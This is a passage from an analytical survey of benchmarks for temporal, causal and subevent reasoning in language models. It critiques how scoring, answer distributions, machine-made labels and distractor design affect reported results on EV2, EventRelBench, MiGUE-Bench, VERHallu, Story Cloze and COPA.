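| GPT-3.5 | 64.8 (53) | 43.9 (16) |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.7 (52) | 47.6 (21) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 (49) | 57.3 (36) |
| Orca2-7B | 60.1 (47) | 45.2 (18) |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2 (39) | 55.2 (33) |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 31.0 (8) | 49.7 (24) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 29.9 (7) | 45.3 (18) |
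| Llama2-7B | 29.7 (6) | 41.2 (12) |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.1 (3) | 51.4 (27) |

Tao and colleagues conclude that relation choice is harder than event choice. This holds after correction for the top seven models, which average about 50% on event choice and 30% on relation choice. The other four do better on relation choice, probably because always giving the same answer raises scores on that task.

The paper's percentages imply how many questions have each answer. Among the relation-choice questions, the most common answers appear to be "after", "is result of" and "is subevent of", each of which is option B in its list. A model that always chose B would get 379 of the 735 questions right, or 51.6%. Seven of the 11 models scored no higher than that. In one of the experiments described below, Vicuna's scores for the three relations are exactly what this strategy would produce, so it very likely chose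 B every time.

The correction for guessing assumes a blind choice among three options, so it inflates relation-choice scores. GPT-4's 63.8% is only 12 points above the majority baseline. Replacing chance with that baseline in the formula lowers GPT-4's corrected score from 46% to 25%.

The same problem affects the comparison between relations. These are the averages for the top seven models:

| | Temporal (%) | Causal (%) | Subevent (%) |
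|---|---|---|---|
| Event choice | 50.1 | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| Relation choice | 43.3 | 58.4 | 52.2 |
| Relation choice, always B | 45.2 | 54.1 | 52.2 |

Temporal questions have the lowest average scores in both forms. In relation choice, however, the averages are close to the baseline and rank the three relations in the same order, so they are weak evidence that one relation is harder than another. Event choice has no comparable most common answer, so its low temporal score is better evidence that temporal questions are really harder.

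Even so, EV2 allows a fairer comparison than separate datasets do. The temporal and causal questions come from the same source, and the same people wrote and checked them under the same instructions. A gap between event choice and relation choice also can't be due to one form using news and the other invented stories.

The two forms are still not perfectly matched. There are 244 more relation-choice questions than event-choice questions, and judging by the counts, the extra ones are probably those whose answer is "vague" or "none". If so, a third of the relation-choice questions test whether a model can recognise that no relation holds, which the event-choice questions never test. How hard event choice is also depends on the distractors, and less plausible distractors would have widened the gap.

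### How much the scores could vary by chance

EV2's questions are a sample of all the questions its builders could have written. Another set of the same size would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

GPT-4 scored 68.4% on 491 questions, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. GPT-4o scored 1.8 points lower, a difference of nine questions, which is too small to show that GPT-4 is better. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it drafted the stories and suggested distractors.

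The margins of error are wider for single relations. The percentages imply that event choice has 124 temporal, 290 causal and 77 subevent questions. A model that scores 50% on the temporal questions has a margin of about 9 points. For one model with the average scores, the gap between temporal and causal questions is 19 points, with a margin of about 10, and the gap between temporal and subevent questions is 11 points, with a margin of about 14. Averaging over seven models reduces these margins, but by less than it would if the models hadn't all answered the same questions. The evidence that temporal questions are harder than causal ones is therefore fairly good, but the difference between temporal and subevent questions could be due to chance.

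These margins don't account for differences in how researchers run a test. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided Event Reasoning*, reran 80% of EV2's questions on several of the same models. GPT-4o scored 71.0% on event choice and 62.9% on relation choice, close to the original results. GPT-3.5 scored 49.4% on event choice, down from 64.8% in the original. That drop is too large to come from the choice of questions, so a different model version or prompt probably caused it.

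Tao and colleagues also state that event choice improves faster than relation choice as models develop. They base this on comparing the 11 models, not successive versions of the same model. The weakest models score near chance on event choice but as high as 51% on relation choice, where repeating one answer gives a higher score than it does on event choice. Scores therefore have more room to rise on event choice, which could produce much of the pattern even if models improved equally in both skills.

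### Event types and particular events

Tao and colleagues report that models do worse with abstract event types than with concrete events. They take this as a sign that models' knowledge of event schemas is weaker than their reasoning about particular cases. The paper's own event-choice scores do not support this. The last column is from an experiment described below.

| Model | Concrete (%) | Abstract (%) | Concrete, with schema (%) |
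|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Orca2-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 71.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 52.5 | 64.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 31.0 | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 29.9 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 29.7 | 45.1 | 44.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.1 | 25.9 | 28.1 |

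Only five of the 11 models score lower on the abstract questions, each by less than 2 points. ChatGLM2, Baichuan2 and Llama2 score at least 15 points higher on them. In relation choice, only three models score lower with abstract types. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, three of ten models scored lower on abstract event-choice questions. One of them was GPT-4o, which had scored higher on those questions in the original test.

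The large gaps may come mostly from how the questions refer to events, rather than from abstraction. An abstract question names the event types, as in "Which event has the subevent of 'think'?" A concrete question refers to events by number, so the model has to find each description in a long list before it can compare the events. A small model could fail at this lookup even if it understood the events.

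### Asking models to state the schema

The abstract version of a scenario is a written event schema. Tao and colleagues used it to test whether models draw on schemas the way people do. They gave five models a concrete question and a list of 20 event types, and asked them to identify each event's type and the relations between types needed to answer the question.

GPT-4 chose the right type for about 73% of events and GPT-4o for 66% to 70%. The other three models scored 10% to 25%, compared with 5% for guessing. GPT-4's F1 on relations was 41% for event-choice questions and 53% for relation-choice questions. GPT-4o did slightly worse, and none of the other models exceeded 29%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models may not use schema knowledge the way humans do.

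The experiment does not establish this, because it did not measure how people solve the questions. It only recorded the types and relations that annotators wrote down. Some of those types are hard to guess. In the courtroom example, one juror's decision to look into the tattoo has the type "hide evidence", and another's panic attack has the type "escape".

The relation score also mixes several skills. A relation counts as correct only if both event types are right. If GPT-4 gets 73% of types right and its errors are independent, both types will be right in about 53% of pairs. Its type errors alone would therefore produce about the score it gets on relation-choice questions. Most of the required relations restate the context with event types in place of numbers. The remaining one, "talk causes kill" in the courtroom example, is the answer to the question, so a model that answers the question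 wrongly also loses marks for its schema.

GPT-3.5 identified only 10% of the types on event-choice questions, but it answered 65% of those questions correctly when they were asked in the ordinary way. It may not need the annotators' types to find an answer, or it may have had trouble with the required output format.

### Giving models the schema

Tao and colleagues then added the schema to the prompt, which gave the type of every event in the question and relations between the types. All 11 models improved on both forms of question. On event choice, the gains ranged from 1 point for Vicuna to 26 for ChatGLM2, and GPT-4 gained 4. On relation choice, they ranged from 0.1 points to 13, and GPT-4 gained 2.

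In the experiment on stating the schema, the relations added to the prompt might have included the answer, because the full list of correct relations contains the one that the question asks about. The paper does not print the prompt, and its description, "relations of these schema events", does not make clear whether that relation was left out. GPT-4's score of only 66% on relation choice suggests that it was, since the model would probably have come close to 100% if the prompt had stated the answer.

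The event types can help even without the relation, because they act as a second description of each event, written by annotators who knew the right answer. With the types in the prompt, a model can answer the abstract question without using the story. The three models with the largest gains on event choice, ChatGLM2, Baichuan2 and Llama2, seem to have done this, since their scores with the schema are within 2 points of their scores on the abstract questions.

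That explanation does not cover the seven strongest models, which scored 3 to 11 points higher with both descriptions than with the better of the two alone. The types may have helped them reason about the story, or a second wording may have made the options easier to tell apart. Testing the models with a plain paraphrase added to each event would help separate these explanations.

The gains also depend on people writing the types. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to produce the types and added its output to the prompt, Llama2's event-choice score fell from 33% to 29%.

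Liu and colleagues also trained an assistant model on part of EV2 to suggest answers. With its help, Llama2 rose to 66% on event choice and from 42% to 64% on relation choice, close to GPT-4's original scores. They attribute the gains to surface patterns in EV2's questions, because the benefit mostly disappeared on another test, in which a model picks the event that ends a sequence from five options. That test is weak evidence, though, since every model they tried scored between 20% and 30% on it without help, and guessing gives 20%.

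The improvement may have other explanations. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the test excluded scenarios used in training, and the same scenario can appear in both abstract and concrete questions. The assistant may also have been better at the task than Llama2 before training on EV2. Llama3.2-3B, which they trained for a similar role in their main system, scores 59% on event choice with no training on EV2. If the assistant was built on the same model, training on EV2 may account for only about 7 of the 32 points that Llama2 gained.

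## How scores differ between relations, benchmarks and models

On EV2's event-choice questions, models from 2024 and earlier did best on causal relations and worst on temporal ones. The order differs on other benchmarks, and on one of them it changes with the question format even for the same model. Some of this disagreement reflects what the models can do, but much of it comes from the answer options, how often each answer is correct, and how researchers calculate the score.

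### ChatGPT in 2023

Before building EV2, Tao, Jin and colleagues tested ChatGPT and three other models on eight existing datasets (*EVEVAL*, 2023). The causal questions came from e-CARE, which tests plausibility without a passage. The temporal questions came from TRACIE, in which a model reads a short story and judges whether a statement about the order of two events is true. The story often only implies one of the events. In one item, a woman sees an advertisement for a family shelter and decides to donate, and the model has to judge whether her guilt began after she saw the advertisement. None of the eight datasets covered subevents.

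ChatGPT scored 78.3% on the causal questions and 54.6% on the temporal ones. Guessing would score 50% on either. Tao and colleagues suggested that causal patterns may be more common in training data, or that temporal order depends more on the particular situation. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on each dataset, did better on the temporal questions (78.4%) than on the causal ones (70.7%). The temporal questions were therefore not hard for every system, although RoBERTa may have learned to use cues in TRACIE, the temporal dataset.

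Eight worked examples raised ChatGPT's causal score to 82.4% and its temporal score to 65.0%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered both scores, the temporal one by 2.5 points. The paper shows the causal score falling from 82.4% to 72.8%, but 82.4% is also the score with eight examples. The drop from the ordinary prompt's 78.3% is 5.5 points. In one failure with step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT had to choose the more plausible result of a man devoting himself to journalism, either that he mastered the popular language or that he became fatter. It reasoned that nothing in the question established either one and answered "neither".

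### Questions from seven older corpora

EventRelBench is much larger, with 34,738 multiple-choice questions about how two events are related. Gong and colleagues built them from labelled event pairs in MATRES, MAVEN-ERE, EventStoryLine, HiEve and three other corpora. About a quarter of the questions are temporal, a quarter causal and a quarter subevent. The rest are about coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same event. Temporal questions have four options (before, after, equal, vague) and the others have two.

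GPT-4o had the highest average of the general models, at 57.4%. That is a modest result, because the published label counts imply that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 46%. Several small models score almost exactly that. GPT-4o's average also includes coreference, and the paper does not break it down by relation. It does so for most other models, but only with one style of prompt, which includes four worked examples with reasoning:

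| Accuracy (%) | Temporal | Causal | Subevent | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.8 | 74.2 | 38.9 | 69.1 |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 38.6 | 69.1 | 20.4 | 67.1 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 32.2 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7 | 71.1 | 48.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 35.3 | 73.8 | 46.9 | 71.8 |
| Most common answer | 33.2 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 52.3 |

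The causal questions are easier than they look because the only options are "causes" and "caused by", so a model never has to determine whether a causal link exists. Causes normally start before their effects, so a model can usually answer by identifying which event started first. In one sample question, nine bombs explode and one person is killed. A model could get the direction right from general knowledge about bombs.

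Temporal scores are close to the majority baseline. Gong and colleagues attribute this to weak handling of long contexts. But they report that models do better on document-level questions than on sentence-level ones, and 74% of the temporal questions are sentence-level.

The answer key may be part of the problem. "Equal" is the right answer to 7% of the sentence-level temporal questions but 43% of the document-level ones, where "vague" is never right. The temporal questions come from corpora with different annotation rules, and the sample prompts list the four labels without defining them, so it is unclear whether overlapping events should be labeled "equal" or by which starts first.

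The extra options do not fully explain DeepSeek-V3's lower score on temporal questions. If it could order events in time as well as it finds the direction of a cause, and never answered "equal" or "vague", it would get about 49% of the temporal questions right, compared with its actual 36%.

Gong and colleagues illustrate a temporal prompt with the sentence "She left the office before the storm hit the city" and ask how "left" relates to "hit". The answer, "before", is in the sentence. Two sentences shown as worked examples contain "after" and "simultaneously". Examples like these teach a model to look for a connective, which doesn't help when a passage has none. The paper describes no step that removes such words from the test questions, so a model may be able to answer some of them correctly without inference.

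### Subevent scores below 50%

On 8,960 two-option questions, random guessing would almost always score within about a point of 50%. ERNIE-3.5 (20.4%), DeepSeek-V3 (38.9%) and Claude-3-Haiku (40.3%) scored far below that, so their low scores must have a systematic cause.

The labels are one possible explanation for ERNIE-3.5's low score. The options are "Super-Sub" and "Sub-Super", and the model has to infer that the first half of the label describes the first event named in the question. If ERNIE-3.5 answered every question but reversed the meaning of the labels, it identified the larger event correctly in about 80% of pairs.

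The sample question shows that the answer key can be confusing. In the passage, the band ZZ Top launched a tour in support of an album, and the task is to label how "tour" relates to "support". According to the key, the tour contains the support. But the tour was one of the ways of supporting the album, so a careful reader could just as well choose the opposite label.

The worked examples may have lowered scores. ERNIE-3.5's average over all four relations fell from 56.7% with no examples to 48.2% with examples and reasoning. If the whole drop came from subevent questions, its score on them without examples would have been about 54%, roughly chance.

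The scoring program may also have failed to recognise the form of some answers. Claude-3-Haiku's results on causal questions suggest this, with an accuracy of 61.3% but a macro-F1 of 38.5%. If the two labels were equally common and all answers were valid, macro-F1 could not fall below about 54% at that accuracy. The lower score makes sense if the calculation treated invalid answers as a third label. Without the models' raw answers, nobody can tell how much each problem contributed, and the subevent scores are poor evidence of what these models know about parts and wholes.

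### What fine-tuning added

Gong and colleagues also built EventRelInst, a training set of 47,916 questions and answers, and used it to fine-tune (further train) several open models. Fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 53.1% to 60.0%, above GPT-4o's score.

The gain could come from better inference about events or from familiarity with the labels and format. Most training questions come from the same corpora as the test questions, so both follow the same annotation habits. Gong and colleagues removed training sentences that also appear in the test, but do not describe keeping the training and test articles separate.

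The results for each style of prompt are more revealing than the average:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.8 | 63.7 | 57.4 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 53.9 | 63.3 | 57.5 |
| Four worked examples | 53.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 51.1 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

The fine-tuned model leads GPT-4o by 6 points when it sees only the question, which is the format it was trained on. With worked examples and reasoning, it trails by almost 3. If it had become better at working out relations, the improvement should have survived the addition of a few examples. But prompt length may also explain the drop. Training prompts were at most 600 tokens (pieces of words) long, and a model can do worse on longer prompts even if it has become better at the task.

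The gain is also uneven across relations. In the only prompt style with results broken down by relation, fine-tuning raised scores by 10.5 points on coreference, 2.7 on causal relations and 2.6 on temporal relations, but lowered them by 1.4 on subevents. Most of the improvement in that style was therefore on coreference, which is not a temporal, causal or part-whole relation. Only 864 of the training questions concern subevents, so the model had little to learn from on that relation. Overall, the results fit learned conventions better than improved reasoning about relations. Training on one corpus and testing on another, with different annotators and differently worded options, would be a fairer test.

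For models without fine-tuning, asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-4o gained 0.1 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.3.

### Newer models on Chinese news

The most recent scores come from MiGUE-Bench, which *From Single- to Cross-Document* introduced in July 2026. Most of its material is Chinese news from 2022 to 2024. Its builders left out event pairs with overt connectives and favored pairs that GPT-4o initially got wrong. Temporal and causal questions have four options, and subevent questions have three. Some questions are about two events in one article, and others are about events in two articles.

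| Accuracy (%) | Temporal, one article | Causal, one article | Subevent, one article | Temporal, two articles | Causal, two articles | Subevent, two articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 71.0 | 67.8 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 70.5 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 66.0 | 63.7 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 81.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.7 | 63.0 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 55.7 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 79.6 | 67.3 | 62.9 | 84.8 |
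| Qwen3-30B | 41.0 | 49.3 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 51.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 46.0 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 33.9 | 61.7 |

Here subevents are the easiest relation for 11 of the 12 models tested, and causal relations are usually the hardest. Each column is based on about 300 questions, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The lead for subevents is therefore reliable, but the small gaps between temporal and causal scores within one article are uncertain for any single model.

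The subevent scores may overstate the models' understanding, but this is hard to judge because the paper does not report how often each answer option is correct. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, rises from 60% to 79% when the events are in different articles. A model that often chose "no subevent relation" would show this rise if that were the correct answer to most of the questions about events in different articles.

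Most models did better on temporal questions and worse on causal ones when the events were in different articles than when they were in the same one. The benchmark's builders suggest that a second article supplies extra clues about time, such as publication dates, while different accounts of an event make its causes harder to identify. The two strongest models, Claude-4.5-Opus and GPT-5.2-Pro, instead improved slightly on causal questions. The questions also differed between the two settings, which could explain some of the change in scores.

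### Machine-made labels

Language models produced MiGUE-Bench's first set of labels. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max each labelled every pair of events, and a label was kept if all three agreed. When they disagreed, a stronger model such as Claude-4.5-Opus chose the label. Software also copied labels to pairs whose events appear in different articles. For example, if two articles report the same earthquake and one links it to a landslide, the earthquake in the other article gets the same link.

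In a manual check of 100 labels within single articles, 82% were correct. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be between 73% and 88%. People then reviewed every question in the finished benchmark, but the paper does not report how many labels they changed or how accurate the final answer key is.

This review is important because favouring pairs that GPT-4o got wrong also favours pairs with wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled and GPT-4o recognises the true relation 75% of the time. Its answer would differ from the label on 225 of the 900 correctly labelled pairs and on at least 75 of the 100 mislabelled ones. Mislabelled pairs would then make up at least a quarter of the pairs it "got wrong", compared with a tenth of all pairs.

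The benchmark may also favour Claude-4.5-Opus. If GPT-4o's vote differed from the final label, the three votes were not unanimous, so Claude-4.5-Opus, the stronger model, must have decided. It could therefore have labelled many of the benchmark's pairs. Claude-4.5-Opus scores highest of the 12 models on all three relations when both events are in one article, but only on causal relations when they are in two different articles. Its lead may be real, but showing that would require an independent answer key.

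### Start times, end times and chains of causes

Another MiGUE-Bench task gives a model at least two articles, with absolute dates removed, and asks it to order three or more events, first by when they started and then by when they ended. Gemini-3-Pro scored 66% on start order and 38% on end order, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82% and 63%, and Qwen3-Max scored 44% and 20%.

The builders conclude that models have a limited grasp of how long events last. However, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 84% on starts and 83% on ends, and Claude-4.5-Opus scored 87% and 81%, so not all models have this weakness. The trial behind MATRES showed that people also find end times hard, so some of the end times in the answer key may be guesses.

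A further task tests whole chains of causes. The model sees a set of candidate chains and has to pick every one that is valid and complete. In the harbour story, one correct chain would be storm, flooding, loudspeaker failure, megaphone. The benchmark uses three kinds of distractor:

- An irrelevant link joins events with no causal connection, as in storm, flooding, burned bread.
- An incomplete path leaves out an event, as in flooding, loudspeaker failure, megaphone.
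- An incorrect order rearranges related events, as in flooding, storm, loudspeaker failure.

On causal chains, Claude-4.5-Opus scored 58%, GPT-5.2-Pro 44%, DeepSeek-V3.2 28% and Gemini-3-Pro 22%. The same models scored much higher on single causal pairs, but there are more ways to get a chain wrong. Every causal link in an incomplete path is true, so a model that picks one may have understood every link but failed to notice that an event was missing. The scores do not show which wrong answers the models chose.

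The instructions may cause errors too. The task asks for the longest chains, but the answer key includes every chain that cannot be extended. In the harbour story, the flooding also led an electrician to replace the cable box. The chain from storm to flooding to replacement cannot be extended, but it is shorter than the one that ends with the megaphone, so a model that took "longest" literally would leave it out and lose the point.

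### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested several of them on temporal relations in two sets of news articles, TimeBank-Dense and TDD-Man. The event pairs in TDD-Man are further apart in the text. The paper also tested the models on date arithmetic, such as working out when a war ended if it began in 360 BC and lasted eight years. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, can run with its reasoning switched on or off.

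| Score (%) | TimeBank-Dense | TDD-Man | Date arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 27.8 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 40.8 | 31.6 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 43.4 | 36.7 | 88.2 |
| Best system trained on the corpus | 70.2 | 57.9 | – |

Step-by-step reasoning added 59 points on date arithmetic, 13 on TimeBank-Dense and 4 on TDD-Man. It helps much more with calculations than with deciding what a news report implies or what a label means.

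On TimeBank-Dense, GPT-5-mini scores 27 points below the best trained system, which uses a language model with only 125 million parameters. That system was trained on examples of how the corpus's annotators use the six labels, while GPT-5-mini was given only the label names and an instruction to answer "none" if unsure, where "none" stands for the corpus's "vague" label. Most "vague" labels record a disagreement between annotators, which a model cannot predict by reasoning about the article. If "vague" is as common in the test articles as in the whole corpus (46%), always answering "none" would score higher than GPT-5-mini.

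GPT-5-mini could usually tell whether one event came before or after another, but it did poorly when one event included the other or the two were simultaneous. These distinctions can be subtle. In one item, a Hungarian astronaut is leaving for the United States and will move to his company's headquarters there. The answer key lists the leaving and the move as simultaneous, but a reader could also say that leaving was the first part of the move.

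Li and Carenini also tested keeping only the sentences that contain the two events. On TimeBank-Dense, where the events are close together, GPT-5-mini's score rose slightly, from 43.4% to 45.2%. On TDD-Man it fell by about 9 points, so the text in between had been helping the model somewhat.

### The same relations in video

*VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about events in 574 clips from *Mr. Bean*, a comedy whose main character rarely behaves as expected. Like EV2, it has event-choice and relation-choice questions for all three relations. Event-choice questions have seven options, and relation-choice questions have three, including "none".

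On event choice, Gemini-3-Pro scored 66% on causal, 55% on temporal and 40% on subevent questions. On relation choice, the order was reversed, with 30% on causal, 35% on temporal and 40% on subevent questions. People scored between 85% and 95% on every type.

The right answer is "none" for 82% of the causal relation-choice questions, 67% of the subevent questions and 50% of the temporal questions. Always answering "none" would score higher than Gemini-3-Pro on all three. A model that tends to report relations where there are none loses the most points on causal questions, because they have the highest share of unrelated pairs.

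QwenVL-2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, is an extreme case of this tendency. It found 50% of the real causal relations, but only 10% of the causal relations it reported were correct. A program that always claimed a causal link and chose its direction at random would also find 50%, and 9% of its claims would be correct.

The printed prompt also uses "before" to mean that event B occurs before event A, but "cause" to mean that event A causes event B. On the temporal questions, a model that reads "before" in the same direction as "cause" will give the opposite of the answer in the key.

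### Why the ranking changes

The table puts one model from each benchmark that covers more than one relation side by side. Scores corrected for guessing are in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | Temporal (%) | Causal (%) | Subevent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvEval, ChatGPT | 54.6 (9) | 78.3 (57) | – |
| EventRelBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 35.8 (14) | 74.2 (48) | 38.9 (−22) |
| MiGUE-Bench within one article, Claude-4.5-Opus | 71.0 (61) | 67.8 (57) | 82.9 (74) |
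| VERHallu event choice, Gemini-3-Pro | 55.0 (47) | 65.7 (60) | 40.0 (30) |
| VERHallu relation choice, Gemini-3-Pro | 35.0 (3) | 30.0 (−5) | 40.0 (10) |

A model can score higher on one relation than another just because the questions have fewer options. On EventRelBench, a model that identified the relation correctly for half of all pairs and guessed at the rest would score 75% on causal questions, which have two options, and 62.5% on temporal questions, which have four. Correcting for guessing removes this effect, but the order of the relations in the table still differs between benchmarks.

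Whether the questions include unrelated pairs matters more. EventRelBench's causal questions all use causally related pairs, so the model only has to find the direction. In VERHallu's relation-choice questions, most pairs are unrelated, so the model also has to recognise when there is no cause. A "causal" score can therefore reflect different skills on different benchmarks.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of relations for the same answers. On VERHallu's relation-choice questions, VideoLLaMA3-7B has its highest accuracy on causal relations (47%), followed by subevent (44%) and temporal (41%). Its F1 scores are in the reverse order, with 23% on temporal, 17% on subevent and 16% on causal relations. Accuracy credits every correct "none" answer, while the F1 that Zhang and colleagues report appears to count only the pairs that have a relation.

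Because of these differences, the benchmarks do not support a general claim that one relation is harder for language models than another. Models score lowest on temporal relations in EV2 and EvEval, but most models on MiGUE-Bench do not. This may reflect progress, since the models on MiGUE-Bench are newer, but the evidence is weak. On MiGUE-Bench questions about one article, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B score higher on causal relations than on temporal ones, as older models did elsewhere, but by only 6 and 8 points. Most of the larger models score higher on temporal ones. MiGUE-Bench also differs from the earlier tests in language, text and answer key.

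The newest models in these evaluations date from late 2025, so none of the evaluations covers the strongest models of December 2026. Their scores can't be reliably estimated from the trend in older models, because the tests changed as well as the models.

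## How the wrong options affect scores

Part of a multiple-choice question's difficulty comes from its distractors. A test writer can keep the passage, the question and the right answer the same and still make the question trivial or very hard. Take this question about the harbour story, whose answer is that the loudspeakers went dead:

*What caused the mayor to fetch a megaphone?*

| Distractors | Examples | What is enough to reject them |
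|---|---|---|
| Unrelated events | A baker burned some bread; a cyclist had a flat tyre; a library closed early | Only "loudspeakers" goes with "megaphone" |
| Related events that are not causes | The choir sang; the mayor finished the speech; an electrician replaced the cable box | Two happened later, and the song did not affect the sound |
| True but indirect causes | A storm crossed the harbour; water flooded the cable box; the festival opened | Knowing that the question wants the direct cause |

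With the first set, a right answer is almost no evidence that a model understands causes. The second set requires some understanding of the story, although a model can reject two of the three wrong options by their timing alone. The third set makes the question unfair as worded, because the storm, the flooding and the opening are all preconditions of the fetching under the MAVEN-ERE definitions. All four options are therefore right unless the question asks for the *direct* cause.

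Adding "direct" creates a new shortcut, because a model can pick the latest event before the one in question. A test writer could block this shortcut by adding an unrelated event between the cause and its effect, such as a gull landing on the stage just after the sound failed.

### Style cues in story endings

The Story Cloze Test gives a four-sentence story and two possible endings. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced the test and claimed that any model that does well on it shows "some level of deeper story understanding". In one item, Ramona is unhappy at work, fails to get a raise, searches the job adverts and arranges an interview. In the right ending she gets the new job at a higher salary, and in the wrong one she no longer has any reason to change jobs.

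The best of the first systems scored 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and characters. It scored 72.4%, about 2 points below the best system of the time. Online workers had written both endings for each story, and their style changed when they wrote a wrong one. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates".

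In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) built a revised test to reduce these cues. They asked workers to change the last sentence of a finished story so that the story no longer made sense. Workers could change the sentence's length by at most three words and were not allowed to simply insert "not". Three other workers had to agree on which ending was right.

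| Accuracy (%) | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Best earlier system, which uses the story | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| People | 100 | 100 |

On the revised test, the system that used the story did worse than the classifier that ignored it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system had picked up on biases in the endings. They do not say whether they retrained it on the new stories, and a lack of retraining could explain some of its drop. The revision left many cues in place, since the classifier still beat guessing by 14.4 points, down from 21.5.

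### Word cues in COPA

COPA, the test of plausible causes and effects, had a similar but smaller problem. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the two options without the premise. It scored 59.6%, while guessing would score about 50%. They traced the difference to common words that appeared more often in one kind of option, right or wrong, than in the other. For example, "the" appeared in only one of the two options in 85 of the 500 training questions, and that option was wrong 61% of the time.

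To remove these cues, the team wrote a mirrored partner for each training question, with the same options but a new premise that made the other option right. One original question asks why a stain came out of a shirt, and the options are that the speaker bleached the shirt or patched it. Its partner asks why the shirt no longer had a hole. Every word in the options therefore appears equally often in right and wrong answers. People who checked 100 questions of each type got all the originals and 97 of the mirrored ones right.

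Kavumba and colleagues kept the test questions the same but split them into 190 "easy" ones, which the model without premises had answered correctly in all three runs, and 310 "hard" ones. They then trained RoBERTa and an older model, BERT, on each version of the training set.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original training set | 83.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT, balanced training set | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
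| RoBERTa, original training set | 91.6 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, balanced training set | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

Training on the balanced set removed BERT's 12-point gap between easy and hard questions but lowered its overall score by only 2 points. BERT had therefore used the cues when they were available, but it could do most of the task without them. The small gains on hard questions may come from more training data, since the balanced set is twice as large as the original. When trained on only half of the balanced set, RoBERTa scored 85.4% on hard questions, almost the same as with the original set.

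Balancing removes cues within the options but not word associations between an option and the premise. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) tested for these associations by shuffling the words in each option. For example, "hammer" and "foot" are associated with a broken toe in any order. RoBERTa still scored 78% on the shuffled options, but this score doesn't measure word association alone, because a reader can often work out an event from its jumbled words.

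### Wrong options from the same activity

Taking every option from the same activity also makes word association less useful. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2024) did this in *COLD* for baking a cake, shopping for groceries, taking a train, planting a tree and riding a bus. They started with about 100 step-by-step descriptions of each activity, written by online workers, and drew a graph by hand of which steps cause which.

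A program then picked sets of three events from the graph. Two are causally linked and become the premise and the right answer. The third becomes the wrong option. It is causally independent of the other two, meaning that it neither causes them nor results from them, and shares no cause with them in the graph. In one question, the model must choose between "first heat oven" and "go to store, buy ingredients" as a cause of turning off the oven. Both are part of baking, but only the first is a cause according to the answer key, since a baker may already have the ingredients at home.

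The graphs produced 4,392 such sets, and different wordings of the same steps expanded them to about 9.5 million questions. Joshi and colleagues tested ten small open models on 10,000 questions per activity. They also made a harder version, in which the wrong option is an event one step away from the premise in the usual order of the activity. These are the averages for the five strongest models:

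| Accuracy (%) | Independent event as wrong option | Nearby event as wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake | 80.6 | 74.9 |
| Grocery shopping | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Taking a train | 74.5 | 67.9 |
| Riding a bus | 69.4 | 64.4 |
| Planting a tree | 77.2 | 81.1 |

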